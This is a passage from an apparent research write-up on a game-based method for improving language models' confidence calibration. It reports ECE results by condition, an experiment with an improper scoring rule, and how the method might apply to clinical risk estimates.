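|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both (REHEARSE) | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, which also made many more answers correct. The game record lowered the ECE by about 0.03 with or without that reasoning. For o3-mini, which already reasons before it replies, the full method reduced the ECE only from 0.101 to 0.087.

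The models probably did not learn from the scores themselves. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds $c-\tfrac14$ for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Unlike the proper rule, this one doesn't reward honesty, although they describe it as doing so. A model that is 60% sure maximises its expected score by claiming as much confidence as the game allows. Even so, the average ECE was only 0.011 worse than with the proper rule. The models may have responded mainly to being told in the notes that they were overconfident.

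A developer could have a model play the game in its assigned role, so that the feedback reflects any confidence the role adds. The game would still correct the model's confidence in its answers, not its estimate of the chance that a patient has had a stroke. A version for risk estimates would need past cases with known outcomes. The developer could instead use those cases to fit an intercept and slope, and the program would apply the same correction every time.
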